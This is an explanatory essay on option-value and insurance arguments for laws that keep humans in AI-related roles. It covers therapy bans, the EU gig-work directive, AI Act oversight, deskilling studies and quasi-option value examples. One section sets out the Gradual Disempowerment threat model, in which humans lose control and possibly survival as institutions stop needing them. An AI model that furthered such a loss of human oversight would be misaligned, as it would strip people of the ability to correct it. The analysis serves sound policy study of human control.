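# Option value and insurance arguments for paying the costs of keeping humans in control of AI

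## What are human-role mandates, and what benefits are they said to forgo?

A human-role mandate is a rule that requires a person to perform a task AI could do, to make the decisions in it, or to be able to override the AI. Lawmakers have written such rules for psychotherapy, the suspension of delivery riders and software that screens job applicants. A mandate's forgone benefit is what people would have gained if it had not restricted delegation to AI. People lose this benefit if an AI system would do the work better, faster or more cheaply than the people the law requires.

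Arguments from option value and insurance try to show that keeping humans in control of AI can be worth the benefits forgone. Much of the theory predates modern AI and comes from environmental economics, law and philosophy, but the political question is current. On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that "humans must always retain control over AI systems", as the Prime Minister's Office reported in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Burnham also said that AI could transform healthcare and drive growth. He stated the principle of human control without exceptions, but gave no figure for what a country should be ready to give up for it.

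### Three kinds of mandate

A task mandate reserves the work itself for a person. Illinois has had one for psychotherapy since 2025. The General Assembly's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* bars anyone from offering therapy to the public, "including through the use of Internet-based artificial intelligence", unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or detect emotions. AI may draft a treatment plan only if the therapist reviews and approves it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $10,000. The act exempts religious counseling, peer support, and self-help material that is not presented as therapy.

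A July guide by Quartz (2026) treats the Illinois rule as current law and describes a matching ban in Nevada. Five more states followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026), though their laws vary widely. Tennessee's prohibits AI systems that present themselves as qualified mental health professionals, which is closer to a rule about advertising than to one reserving the task for humans.

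A decision mandate is looser, because software may do all the preparation as long as a person makes the final decision. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), or Platform Work Directive, sets this rule for people who find work through apps like Uber and Deliveroo. Under Article 10(5), any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or to do something equally harmful, "shall be taken by a human being". An algorithm can still flag a worker and recommend suspension. A separate paragraph requires platforms to have enough staff to oversee their automated systems. These staff must have the training and authority to overrule the systems, and must be protected from dismissal for doing so.

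A directive obliges member states to pass national laws, and the deadline for this one was December 2, 2026. Most governments missed it. Simet and Bacciarelli (2026), in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, counted only Italy, Slovakia and Estonia as ready the day before, in a Union where about 43 million people work through apps. Two days later, Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*, counted four. Article 10(5) therefore does not yet bind platforms in most of the Union.

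An override mandate requires the least human involvement in ordinary operation. The AI system does the work and makes the decisions, but someone must be able to step in. The best-known example is in the EU's AI Act. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they run. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to their own tendency to trust it too much, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it with "a 'stop' button or a similar procedure". The article qualifies these requirements with the phrase "as appropriate and proportionate".

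Article 14 also contains a decision mandate. When a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, the organization using it may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Police, border and asylum authorities are exempt where the law treats this requirement as disproportionate.

Article 14 does not apply yet. The AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, an amending law from July 2026, set later starting dates for the high-risk rules. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as toys and lifts. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, while public authorities have until August 2030 to make theirs comply. Cost was part of the reason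 for the amendments, whose preamble cites late technical standards and a compliance burden "heavier than expected".

Lawmakers defended all three rules on fairly modest grounds. Illinois wanted to protect clients from unqualified providers, the directive is meant to improve working conditions and data protection, and Article 14 is meant to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. These grounds are strongest while people do the job at least as well as the software or reliably catch its mistakes, and they weaken as AI improves. A legislature that wants to reserve therapy for humans after AI has become better at it will need a further reason.

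### The thesis that institutions serve people because they need them

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how humans could lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces them step by step. This could happen even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked.

The argument begins with why economies and states serve human interests tolerably well. Part of the reason is deliberate control, since people vote, boycott, strike and choose what to buy. The other part, which Kulveit and colleagues think is easier to overlook, is that economies and states depend on people. A government funded by taxes on its citizens' work has reason to keep them educated and productive. A ruler who relies on human soldiers must worry that they will refuse an order. Firms need workers and pay them wages, which the workers spend as customers, so production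 follows what people want.

If human work is no longer needed, both supports weaken. A state that draws its revenue from AI companies loses less by neglecting its citizens, and strikers whom software can replace have no leverage. People also can't count on one institution to correct another. If the state steps in to share out AI profits, for example, citizens come to depend on it while it stops depending on them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could lead to an effectively irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly to human extinction.

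The mechanism is plausible, but there is no clean historical test of it. The closest case in the paper is the rentier state, which lives on oil or similar income, taxes its people little and tends to be less accountable to them. That link can be loose, as in Norway, which became a democracy before it found oil. Even a rentier state also needs human officials and police. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty, writing of this dependence that "we have never seen its absence". The thesis is therefore a forecast based on incentives, and readers may reasonably differ widely on how likely it is.

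If it is right, though, it changes the purpose of a mandate. Human officials would be valuable partly because the institution would still need them, whether or not they decide better than a machine. By that reasoning, a task mandate preserves more of the institution's need for people than a stop button does, since a handful of people can oversee a system that has replaced thousands. Kulveit and colleagues do not draw this ranking themselves. But if an institution needs people only because the law requires them, repealing the law would end that need, and a company that would profit from repeal can lobby for it.

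Kulveit and colleagues recommend requiring human oversight of critical decisions, limiting AI autonomy in some domains, and taxing AI revenue. They acknowledge that such measures "will often involve sacrificing potential value". Because firms can then gain by evading the rules and countries can gain by declining to adopt them, they expect limits on AI influence to serve mostly as stopgaps.

### How to estimate a foregone benefit

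How much value, then? Suppose that a public agency decides one million benefit claims a year. The case is hypothetical and so are all its numbers. Under a mandate, officials get 5% of the claims wrong. An AI system working alone would get 3% wrong. The mandate therefore costs

1,000,000 × (0.05 − 0.03) = 20,000 avoidable errors a year.

To express this in money, suppose that an average error does $500 of harm, and that a claim costs $30 to process with officials and $10 without them.

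| | Errors a year | Harm from errors | Handling cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mandate | 50,000 | $25 million | $30 million | $55 million |
| AI alone | 30,000 | $15 million | $10 million | $25 million |
| Foregone benefit | 20,000 | $10 million | $20 million | $30 million |

Two-thirds of the forgone benefit in this example comes from cheaper processing and one-third from accuracy. The processing savings benefit society as a whole only if the officials find other useful work.

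The figure of 20,000 is also a net one, so it doesn't show how many claimants would be better off after the switch and how many would be worse off. If the AI system fails only on claims that officials would also have got wrong, switching to it corrects 20,000 errors and introduces none. If it fails on entirely different claims, switching corrects 50,000 errors and introduces 30,000 new ones, each affecting a claimant whom an official would have treated correctly.

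It also treats every error as equally harmful. If humans make 50,000 errors and the machine makes 30,000, the benefit of the machine's greater accuracy disappears once its average error does five-thirds as much harm as the average human error. That could happen if officials mostly get small sums wrong while the software wrongly cuts people off altogether. The pattern of errors also matters. Officials make scattered mistakes, whereas a single model may repeat one mistake across thousands of similar claims. This is worse for the group affected, but the mistake is perhaps easier to find and correct.

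Other omissions make the estimate too low. AI systems improve, and if their error rate fell to 1%, the number of avoidable errors would double to 40,000. The number of cases may also not be fixed. Where therapists are scarce or expensive, a task mandate leaves some people without therapy, and for them the fair comparison is between an AI therapist and no therapist.

The table covers only one year, so it leaves out what happens to the officials' skills after ten years without practice and whether the agency could take the work back if the software failed. Someone must know the right answer to a claim before anyone can call a decision an error, and the people who know it now are largely the officials. The table also omits the influence that citizens have over an agency staffed by other citizens, which is what concerns Kulveit and colleagues.

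### How cost-benefit analysis would treat the case

Cost-benefit analysis compares policies by adding up each policy's expected gains and losses in a common unit, usually money. A policy passes if its total is positive, or larger than the totals for the alternatives.

The analyst calculates expected value by multiplying each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. If the AI system has a 1% chance each year of a breakdown costing $2 billion, the expected loss is $20 million a year, which the analyst compares with the $30 million that the mandate forgoes. Plain expected value treats a small chance of a huge loss as equal to a certain loss of the average amount. Many people don't see the two as equal, which is one reason they buy insurance.

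Economists discount future money, counting a future dollar for less than a present one, mainly because money invested today would grow and because they expect future people to be richer. At a discount rate r, a sum X that arrives in t years has a present value of X / (1 + r)^t. The choice of rate matters a great deal for mandates because their costs begin at once, while a loss of human influence may lie decades off. A higher rate lowers the present value of both, but it lowers that of the distant harm much more. A harm of $1 billion fifty years from now has a present value of about $228 million at 3% and about $87 million at 5%, while the forgone $30 million a year, continued forever, comes to $1 billion at 3% and $600 million at 5%.

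Analysts price things that nobody sells by willingness to pay, the most a person would give up to obtain a benefit or avoid a loss. The $500 for an error could come from this method. If each of the million claimants would pay $10 to lower the chance of a wrong decision from 5% to 3%, together they would pay $10 million to avoid 20,000 errors, or $500 for each. Poor people can offer less, so harm to them weighs less unless the analyst corrects for income. It is also odd to ask one person what they would pay for something that no one can buy alone, such as a say in how the country runs its affairs.

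Defenders of mandates have three replies to a figure like $30 million a year. The first is irreversibility. Human skill and authority may be slow, costly or impossible to restore once lost, so a mistaken delegation could persist after a society decides to reverse it. The second is that keeping people in the role has option value, because it lets a society change course as it learns more about AI, and insurance value, because it limits the damage if AI fails. The third is that cost-benefit analysis cannot put a price on a society's control over its own affairs, so even a careful analysis is incomplete. Critics respond that such arguments would justify any cost, even though delay also has victims, whose losses the philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to estimate.

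## Can human skills and authority be recovered once they are lost?

People who hand work to AI might need a few months to take some of it back, and might never regain the rest. How reversible a loss is depends on how long restoration would take, what it would cost, how likely it is to succeed and who could start it. A loss that a manager can reverse with a memo is less serious than one that nobody has the authority to reverse.

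The word "irreversible" covers four losses that are easy to confuse. A person can lose a skill through lack of practice. A profession can lose the training path that turns beginners into experts, a slower and less visible loss. An organization can lose know-how that its members never wrote down. People in general can lose the bargaining power they get from institutions needing them.

### Skills that fade without practice

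Some of the best measurements of fading skill come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the large bowel with a camera and removes polyps, growths that sometimes turn into cancer. AI tools mark suspected polyps on the live video. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which they find at least one precancerous polyp.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 doctors performed without AI, some before their clinics introduced an AI tool and some after. The share of patients in whom the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

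The doctors were still using AI for other patients in the later period, so the comparison is evidence of how well a doctor who is used to the tool performs on a day without it. It is weaker evidence about what caused any change, because the study had no comparison group of doctors who never got the tool. Patients in the later period may have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have been busier. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, concludes that such evidence does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

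Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, studied how doctors perform after losing access to AI. Thirteen doctors at three Norwegian clinics performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which they found at least one polyp of 5 millimeters or more.

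| | Before AI | With AI | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate differed significantly between the first phase and the last. Six of the thirteen doctors did worse at the end than at the beginning, five did better and two stayed about the same.

This is reassuring, but it does not contradict the earlier result. Pedersen and colleagues never measured how the doctors performed unaided during the months when they were using AI, so the doctors' skills may have held up throughout or slipped and then recovered. The researchers suggest that deskilling may be temporary and disappear once the tool is removed. If so, recovery takes months at most, since the unaided examinations in the last phase came on average about four to six months after the assisted ones.

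The Norwegian trial also had limited power to detect a loss. For the experienced doctors, the data are compatible with a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the one Budzyń and colleagues found. These doctors did no better with AI than without it, so they may have relied on it very little. The less experienced doctors did benefit from AI, but they were still learning, and months of extra practice could have hidden a loss. Three of them performed fewer than 30 colonoscopies each in the last phase. A count of polyps above 5 millimeters also cannot show whether doctors had become worse at spotting smaller ones.

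A hospital could start this kind of recovery on its own authority by switching the tool off for some examinations. Doctors would then miss any adenomas that only the tool would have helped them find. In a randomized trial of 685 patients that Sánchez reviews, AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. If doctors with that much to gain did one colonoscopy in ten unaided to stay in practice, they would find adenomas in about 1.4 fewer patients per hundred. Experienced doctors like those in Norway, whom the tool did not help, could practice unaided without lowering their detection rate.

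### How an accounting firm relearned a task

The colonoscopy studies cover fairly short periods, and the doctors went on doing most of the work themselves. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) covers people who had handed over nearly all of a task for seven years. They worked at a Northern European accounting firm with almost 1,000 employees, which the paper calls AccComp.

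Some of the firm's accountants kept track of clients' fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value as they age. In the firm's home country, companies may record this loss of value, or depreciation, differently in their accounts and tax returns, and someone has to track the differences from year to year. AccComp bought a specialized program for this around 2008. It was an ordinary accounting package, much simpler than a modern AI model, and it worked extremely well. The accountants entered the prices and the depreciation method, and the program produced a finished tax form. They were legally responsible for these forms but gradually stopped checking them.

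In 2015 managers withdrew the program to simplify the firm's computer systems. Its replacement had no functions for fixed assets, so the accountants had to go back to spreadsheets, and they found that they could no longer reliably calculate and report depreciation. They had also forgotten, or had never known, that someone needed to allocate the differences between the accounting and tax figures, which the old program had done automatically. The firm discovered the omission some months later, when clients and the tax agency began asking why the balance sheets did not match. The one employee whose job was to keep up the team's knowledge had already quit.

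AccComp first called in consultants from the company that had made the program, who traced the missing figures and corrected the reports. The accountants then analysed old spreadsheets and client records to work out how the program had done its calculations. They studied its manual and the tax rules, held workshops on sample cases and wrote instructions for their successors. Managers also sent them on outside courses, which were now compulsory. By mid-2017, about two years after the program's withdrawal, their skills were clearly improving.

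Rinta-Kahila and colleagues don't estimate the cost, but their earlier paper on the firm, *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018), gives some idea of it. One accountant who used to handle fixed assets as a side task now spent most of her time on them.

The recovery depended on circumstances that might not exist elsewhere. The tax rules were in writing, the old program's output was still available, and the program's maker still employed people who understood the subject. If the expertise had existed only inside an AI model, the firm would have had no consultants to call. People who have lost a skill may also not want it back. The accountants did not start the recovery. They asked managers to automate the task again, and the managers refused because they thought accountants ought to understand it.

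Two years is a tolerable recovery time for bookkeeping, where the firm could correct its mistakes afterwards, but it would be useless in an emergency. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues cite research that traces some plane crashes to pilots who had lost skills and could not respond when the automation failed. A useful measure of irreversibility therefore compares how long people need to relearn a task with how long they would have.

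The evidence from this case is detailed but narrow. Only four of the people interviewed had lost skills, and they were describing the process from memory. The researchers also chose to study skill loss at AccComp after discovering it had happened there. They can explain how skills erode unnoticed, but they cannot tell from one firm how often this happens.

### The path that produces new experts

One of the AccComp accountants had no skill to recover because she had not handled fixed assets before the program arrived and had never learned to do the work by hand, as Rinta-Kahila and colleagues note in the earlier paper. She had to learn the task from the beginning, whereas an experienced colleague could refresh her own memory of it.

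A profession may lose its training path while its senior members are still excellent, because beginners often learn on simple cases, which are usually the easiest to automate. The loss then goes unnoticed for years. Suppose a profession has 900 members with 30-year careers, spread evenly by age, so that 30 retire and 30 join each year. If it stops training newcomers, it still has 600 members after ten years and 300 after twenty. Those 300 are all in their last decade of work, and they are the only people who can teach. If the profession then restarts a five-year training program, half of them will have retired before the first class graduates. If it waits thirty years, nobody is left to teach.

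The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why this loss, unlike individual forgetting, has a deadline. Recovery takes at least one full course of training, which in colonoscopy means hundreds of procedures, according to research that Pedersen and colleagues cite. It also needs teachers, beginners willing to enter the field, and patients or clients who will accept a beginner when a machine is available. A professional body or a ministry could start the recovery, but a single hospital probably could not.

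AI tutors might make retraining cheaper. This would help a society that chose to take work back from AI, but it would help much less if people were taking work back because their AI systems had failed or they no longer trusted those systems.

The US Navy's return to celestial navigation is an encouraging case. Navigators used to find their position at sea by measuring the angles of the sun and stars with a sextant. Satellite navigation made this seem unnecessary. *Charting a New Course* (Arneson, 2015), a Navy article, reports that the university-based officer program dropped the subject in 2000 and the Naval Academy removed it in 2006. The Los Angeles Times' *In the era of GPS, Naval Academy revives celestial navigation* reports that the Academy ended its full course in 1998 and that the Navy ended all training in the fleet in 2006.

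The Navy then worried that cyberattacks or equipment failures could leave its ships without satellite positions, and in 2011 it restored celestial navigation training for ship navigators. In 2015, at the direction of the Chief of Naval Operations, the Naval Academy put three hours of celestial navigation back into a required course for third-year students.

Three hours of lessons is only enough to introduce celestial navigation, which used to have its own required course. Arneson describes the lessons as covering basic principles and theories, and hundreds of students also get some practice on summer cruises. A student who has had the three hours knows what a sextant is for but is far less skilled than an experienced navigator, who can fix a ship's position to within about a mile and a half.

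Still, the revival was quick and apparently cheap. The Academy had kept its sextants, and the method was in textbooks. Most importantly, the US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, even when the Navy did, and one of its instructors shared his materials, the Los Angeles Times reports. Otherwise, the Navy would have had to look for retired navigators, who were becoming scarce. A foundation set up in the 1980s to keep the skill alive had more than 500 navigators at its peak but disbanded in 2002 because, in its founder's words, "the old celestial navigators all passed away."

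### Knowledge that nobody wrote down

Unlike celestial navigation, much of what organizations know can't be set down in a textbook. The sociologists MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) argue in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* that such knowledge can disappear altogether. They define tacit knowledge as knowledge that "has not been (and perhaps cannot be) formulated explicitly" (quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*). Riding a bicycle is the usual example. People learn it by practice, and hardly anyone could write instructions that would work for a beginner.

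If tacit knowledge exists only in the people who have it, it lasts only as long as they do, unless they pass it on in person. MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if every country stopped designing nuclear weapons and the designers died without successors, the weapons would in an important sense have been uninvented. The physics would still be in the textbooks, but anyone who wanted a bomb would have to rediscover much of the craft.

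The two sociologists' best evidence is how hard it was to copy the atomic bomb. In June 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, the measurements and a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe and Stalin gave them top priority, but they needed four years to build a copy, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to build the original. The Soviets spent part of that time producing plutonium in a country devastated by war, as the sociologists acknowledge in a newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* Britain also took longer than the Americans had, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

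By the 1990s, the weapons laboratories had design programs of up to a million lines of code, but weapons designers there told Mackenzie and Spinardi that human judgment was still needed. The United States had at most a few dozen fully experienced designers at the time.

The claim is that reinvention would be slow but possible, and that a crude weapon might not take very long. In disarmament, irreversibility is the aim. *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament* (Ritchie, 2023) includes the erosion of tacit knowledge among the steps that would make disarmament last. Defenders of human-role mandates fear the same process in fields where they want the knowledge to survive.

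The US nuclear weapons program suffered a small-scale loss of skills with Fogbank, a secret material used in some warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, needed new Fogbank to refurbish the W76, a warhead carried on submarines. According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the program had last made the material in the 1980s and had kept few records of the process. Almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left. Apart from a small pilot plant, the production facilities no longer existed.

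The agency recognized the risk in 2000 and sensibly planned to build a new plant early enough for two years of trial production, use the pilot plant to learn in the meantime, and consider a substitute material. But the new plant opened about a year late, the pilot work lost its funding for a time, and the agency dropped the substitute because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In March 2007 it found problems with its final batches. It finished the first refurbished warhead in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

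According to the GAO, the delay came with a $69 million cost overrun: $22 million to solve the production problems, $23 million to develop the substitute after all, and $24 million to keep an assembly plant and its technicians on standby. Only the $22 million was the direct cost of relearning how to make the material. The total excludes the new plant itself, for which Godsberg's *Thought for the day, courtesy of Fogbank* cites press reports of $50 million and $23 million.

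The weapons agency denied having lost the recipe. In answers that the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation published as *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the closure of the old plant and said that retirements had made it harder to start again. Both accounts can be largely true, since an organization can keep a recipe and still be unable to follow it. *Curating the Stockpile*, a note by the campaign group NukeWatch on a later article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, sums up the solution as "It's the impurity, stupid!" A recipe can omit an impurity because nobody added it on purpose.

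The Fogbank story is therefore less dramatic than it is sometimes made out to be. The agency says it was producing the material successfully from the spring of 2008, roughly two years after the new plant opened, which is as long as it had originally allowed. The GAO observes that the plant's delay in opening was almost exactly as long as the program's delay. Because the knowledge had been lost, the agency needed a long time to relearn it, and poor management meant it started too late. Whether closing the old plant was a mistake depends on what it would have cost to keep a hazardous process running for years without orders.

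The Navy had an easier time than the weapons agency because it had working equipment, could use teachers from outside, and settled for a basic standard, whereas a warhead material has to be right. A government that wanted to keep the option of reclaiming a task from AI could copy the Navy's advantages fairly cheaply by preserving equipment, recording methods and paying at least one institution to keep practicing and teaching the task. Written records alone would probably not be enough.

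### What a recoverable loss is worth

If people can regain a lost capability, an analyst can estimate the cost of losing it and compare that with the cost of a mandate. Let K be the direct cost of retraining, T the number of years recovery takes, and D the extra harm in each of those years because people are out of practice. The loss then costs K + T × D.

The imaginary benefits agency from the previous section decides a million claims a year and forgoes $30 million a year by keeping officials in charge. Suppose it delegates the claims to AI, has to take them back after ten years, and its officials now get 10% wrong instead of 5%. That is 50,000 extra errors a year, or $25 million at $500 each. If the officials need two years to recover and their training costs $10 million, the total cost is $60 million, compared with $300 million for keeping officials in charge for those ten years.

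These figures are invented too, and they leave out discounting and any harm the AI did before the agency stopped using it. They also assume that the agency still has officials to retrain. If the real numbers are anything like these, the prospect of a slow and painful recovery may well justify having officials decide a few percent of the claims to stay in practice, but it does not justify keeping them in charge of every claim. The calculation changes if recovery takes decades, if errors in the meantime are deadly, or if recovery has a good chance of failing.

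### Bargaining power and permanent disempowerment

In all of these cases, someone with authority could order the capability restored. AccComp's managers made training compulsory, the Chief of Naval Operations changed a curriculum, and the weapons agency could spend federal money and call on national laboratories. The fourth loss is different because bargaining power is part of what gives people authority.

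If Kulveit and colleagues are right, a government that no longer depends on its citizens has much less reason to serve them. Citizens who want their influence back would then have to persuade it to act against its own interests. They could still vote, but only to any effect if those in power respected the result. The less leverage people have, the harder it is to regain. Losing a skill doesn't create the same obstacle, since an accountant who has forgotten how to calculate depreciation can still take a course.

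The argument can be reconstructed as a comparison, though Kulveit and colleagues do not put it this way. Let c be what those who run the institutions would lose by restoring human roles, and L the largest loss that citizens could impose on them for refusing. Citizens can force a reversal only while L is greater than c. Delegation lowers L, because the institutions depend on fewer people. It may also raise c, because those in charge would have more to give up by going back. Once L falls below c, citizens can no longer compel those in charge to restore human roles, though they can still appeal to their consciences.

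Permanent disempowerment means that people have lost effective influence over their economy, culture and state, and no group of them has the means to regain it. Whether it is permanent depends on those means, not on how much time has passed. A country that relies on AI for a century and then votes successfully to stop was never permanently disempowered, while another could become so in a decade. This could happen even if people kept their skills. Millions might still be able to do accounts or examine patients, but nobody in power would need them to.

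There are at least two objections to this conclusion. First, formal power may not need leverage behind it. If AI systems reliably obey the courts and elected officials, a vote could still change policy even though no voter's work is needed. This is probably the main point of disagreement, because Kulveit and colleagues expect formal rights to weaken once institutions stop depending on the people who hold them. Second, the cost c might be small, because those in charge of a society that AI had made very rich could afford to give people back a good deal of influence.

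Historical examples do not settle whether people could recover lost authority. Movements for the vote won concessions, partly by persuasion, from rulers who could have refused. But those rulers still needed workers, taxpayers and soldiers, so their behavior is weak evidence of how rulers who needed none of these would act.

Critics can also argue that a gradual loss gives people warning, so they could act while L is still greater than c. AccComp gives some reason to doubt this, because its accountants did not notice they had lost their skills until the program disappeared. Nothing had tested those skills before then. Leverage could fade unnoticed too, because workers find out how much a strike can achieve only by striking.

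AccComp also provides the closest thing in these studies to direct evidence that losing a skill can mean losing leverage. Rinta-Kahila and colleagues observe that a firm that loses its own expertise gives its software supplier more bargaining power over it. But recovery was still possible at that scale, since AccComp had money, courts to protect its contracts and a choice of other suppliers. A whole society that depended on AI would have no outside institution to turn to.

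The evidence is very uneven. The few measurements of individual skill point in different directions. Well-documented cases of lost training paths and tacit knowledge show what can happen and why, but not how often. Nobody has observed people permanently losing their bargaining power, and the claim that they could rests on reasoning about incentives and on simulations whose results follow from their builders' assumptions. This is a problem for anyone who defends mandates on grounds of irreversibility, because the best-documented losses are mostly repairable and there is least evidence for the one that might be permanent. Evidence of fading skill supports regular practice and protected training. A mandate broad enough to keep institutions dependent on people needs the argument about bargaining power, and has to be justified while that argument is still uncertain.

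## Why can it pay to keep humans in control while learning about AI?

Uncertainty about AI can be a reason to keep people in charge for a while. A society that delegates a task to AI and later regrets it may be unable to go back, while one that waits can still delegate if AI turns out to serve it well, and loses only the benefits of the years in between. In the 1970s, economists worked out when this difference justifies waiting. They were writing about wilderness, so applying their argument to rules that keep humans in certain roles goes beyond what they wrote, but other economists have since built models of AI adoption on the same idea.

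### The wilderness case

Suppose a government owns a tract of wild land and must decide whether to develop it now or leave it alone for the time being. A conventional cost-benefit analysis would choose whichever option has the larger expected benefits. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and the economist Claude Henry, in a paper of the same year, showed that this method is biased toward development if development is irreversible, the future benefits of development or preservation are uncertain, and the government can learn more about them before it next has to decide.

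*Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann, 1989) illustrates the argument with a wild relative of corn that botanists had found in the mountains of Jalisco, Mexico. The plant is perennial, whereas farmers have to sow ordinary corn every year. A successful hybrid of the two could save American farmers $4 billion a year in seed and soil preparation, according to a rough estimate in *The Economic Theory of Nature Preservation* (Fisher and Krutilla, 1983). But people wanted to develop the plant's habitat, and nobody knew whether breeders would succeed.

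Fisher and Hanemann assume that preserving the land has a one in four chance of producing any benefit from the new corn, and that the benefit could be as high as $6.8 billion. On average, the future benefits are $0.76 billion from preservation and $3.11 billion from development. A government that waits does not give up the $3.11 billion, because it can still develop the land later, and it can keep the land wild if the corn turns out to be valuable. Fisher and Hanemann calculate that this chance to learn before choosing is worth $328 million, so the government should develop the land at once only if doing so brings at least that much more in the first period than preservation would.

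The $328 million is a quasi-option value, the value of being able to learn before making an irreversible choice, given that the choice has been kept open. To derive it, let D be the future value of development, P the future value of preservation, and E[ ] the expected value of whatever stands in the brackets. A government that has to choose without learning anything new can do no better than the larger of the two averages, max(E[D], E[P]). A government that learns the true values first can pick the better one each time, which gives it E[max(D, P)] on average. The difference is the quasi-option value:

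quasi-option value = E[max(D, P)] − max(E[D], E[P])

The value of learning cannot be negative, because a government that has learned something can always make the choice it would have made without learning it. The value is zero if nothing the government could learn would change its choice.

This argument does not require an aversion to risk, which is a preference for a certain sum over a gamble with the same average. The formula contains only expected values, so a government that did not mind gambling would still wait if the quasi-option value were large enough. Critics of a mandate therefore cannot answer the wilderness argument simply by saying that its defenders are too averse to risk. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) points out that an older concept of option value did depend on attitudes to risk, and could be positive or negative.

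Fisher and Hanemann prove the result only for all-or-nothing choices, and they assume that benefits rise in proportion to the amount of land developed. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, an analysis published by the research institute Resources for the Future, concludes that the result holds more widely than economists had recognized, but that it fails if people are very unwilling to accept less now in return for more later.

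Evidence on the size of quasi-option value is thin. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in its guide to environmental cost-benefit analysis, describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count the forest's benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the chance to spend another year learning about the improvements was worth more than 75% of what respondents would pay for them on average. These results don't suggest a typical figure, and there is no reason to expect one for AI.

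### A two-period example

Suppose a society must decide whether humans or AI will run a public service over two periods. The figures are hypothetical, the units could be billions of dollars, and there is no discounting. Human control yields 6 in each period. Delegation to AI yields 10 in the first period. In the second, it yields 10 with a probability of 0.8 and −30 with a probability of 0.2. A society that delegates in the first period cannot reverse the decision. A society that keeps humans in control in the first period learns before the second whether delegation would yield 10 or −30.

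| Policy | Period one | Period two, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegate now | 10 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−30) = 2 | 12 |
| Keep humans throughout | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| Keep humans, learn, then choose | 6 | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 6 = 9.2 | 15.2 |

The first two policies tie, and the third is better than both because it avoids the loss of 30 and still gets most of the benefits of AI. The quasi-option value is 9.2 − 6 = 3.2, because a society that waited without learning anything would keep human control in the second period and get 6.

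Learning also raises the break-even cost, the highest first-period cost at which a mandate is still at least as good as immediate delegation. The mandate's actual cost in that period is 10 − 6 = 4. If the society expects to learn nothing, keeping humans in control gives it 6 in the second period instead of 2, so the break-even cost is also 4. If it expects to learn, it will get 9.2 instead of 2, and the break-even cost rises to 7.2.

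The break-even cost of 7.2 assumes that the information arrives before the second period. If there were only a 50% chance of that, waiting would be worth 13.6 and the break-even cost would be 5.6. If the information could only arrive later, the break-even cost would be 4 again. The OECD likewise says that ignorance nobody can resolve gives no reason for delay.

The best policy in this example is also temporary. In four cases out of five, the society learns that the AI is safe and then delegates. A mandate that lawmakers never review, or that they cannot repeal because the protected profession is too powerful, forgoes that benefit and is worth only 12. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026), a study of how firms adopt AI, similarly argues from earlier work on investment that a sequence of decisions counts as an option only if the holder has a credible right to choose later and a meaningful choice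 to make. For a mandate, this means the society must be able to delegate if the news is good and refuse if it is bad. It also needs people who can do the work, which a mandate that keeps humans in control in name only would not provide.

### Two meanings of option value

Investors use "option value" in another sense, which can lead to a different verdict. *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) explains how the two senses are related. Quasi-option value measures how much learning is worth to someone who has postponed a decision, but leaves out what they gave up by postponing it. The investors' version, which the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck described in a 1994 book on investment, counts that loss. It measures how much better off people are if they can wait and learn than if they must act now or never. Fisher argued in 1997 that the two concepts were equivalent, but later work,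 including Traeger's, showed that they are not.

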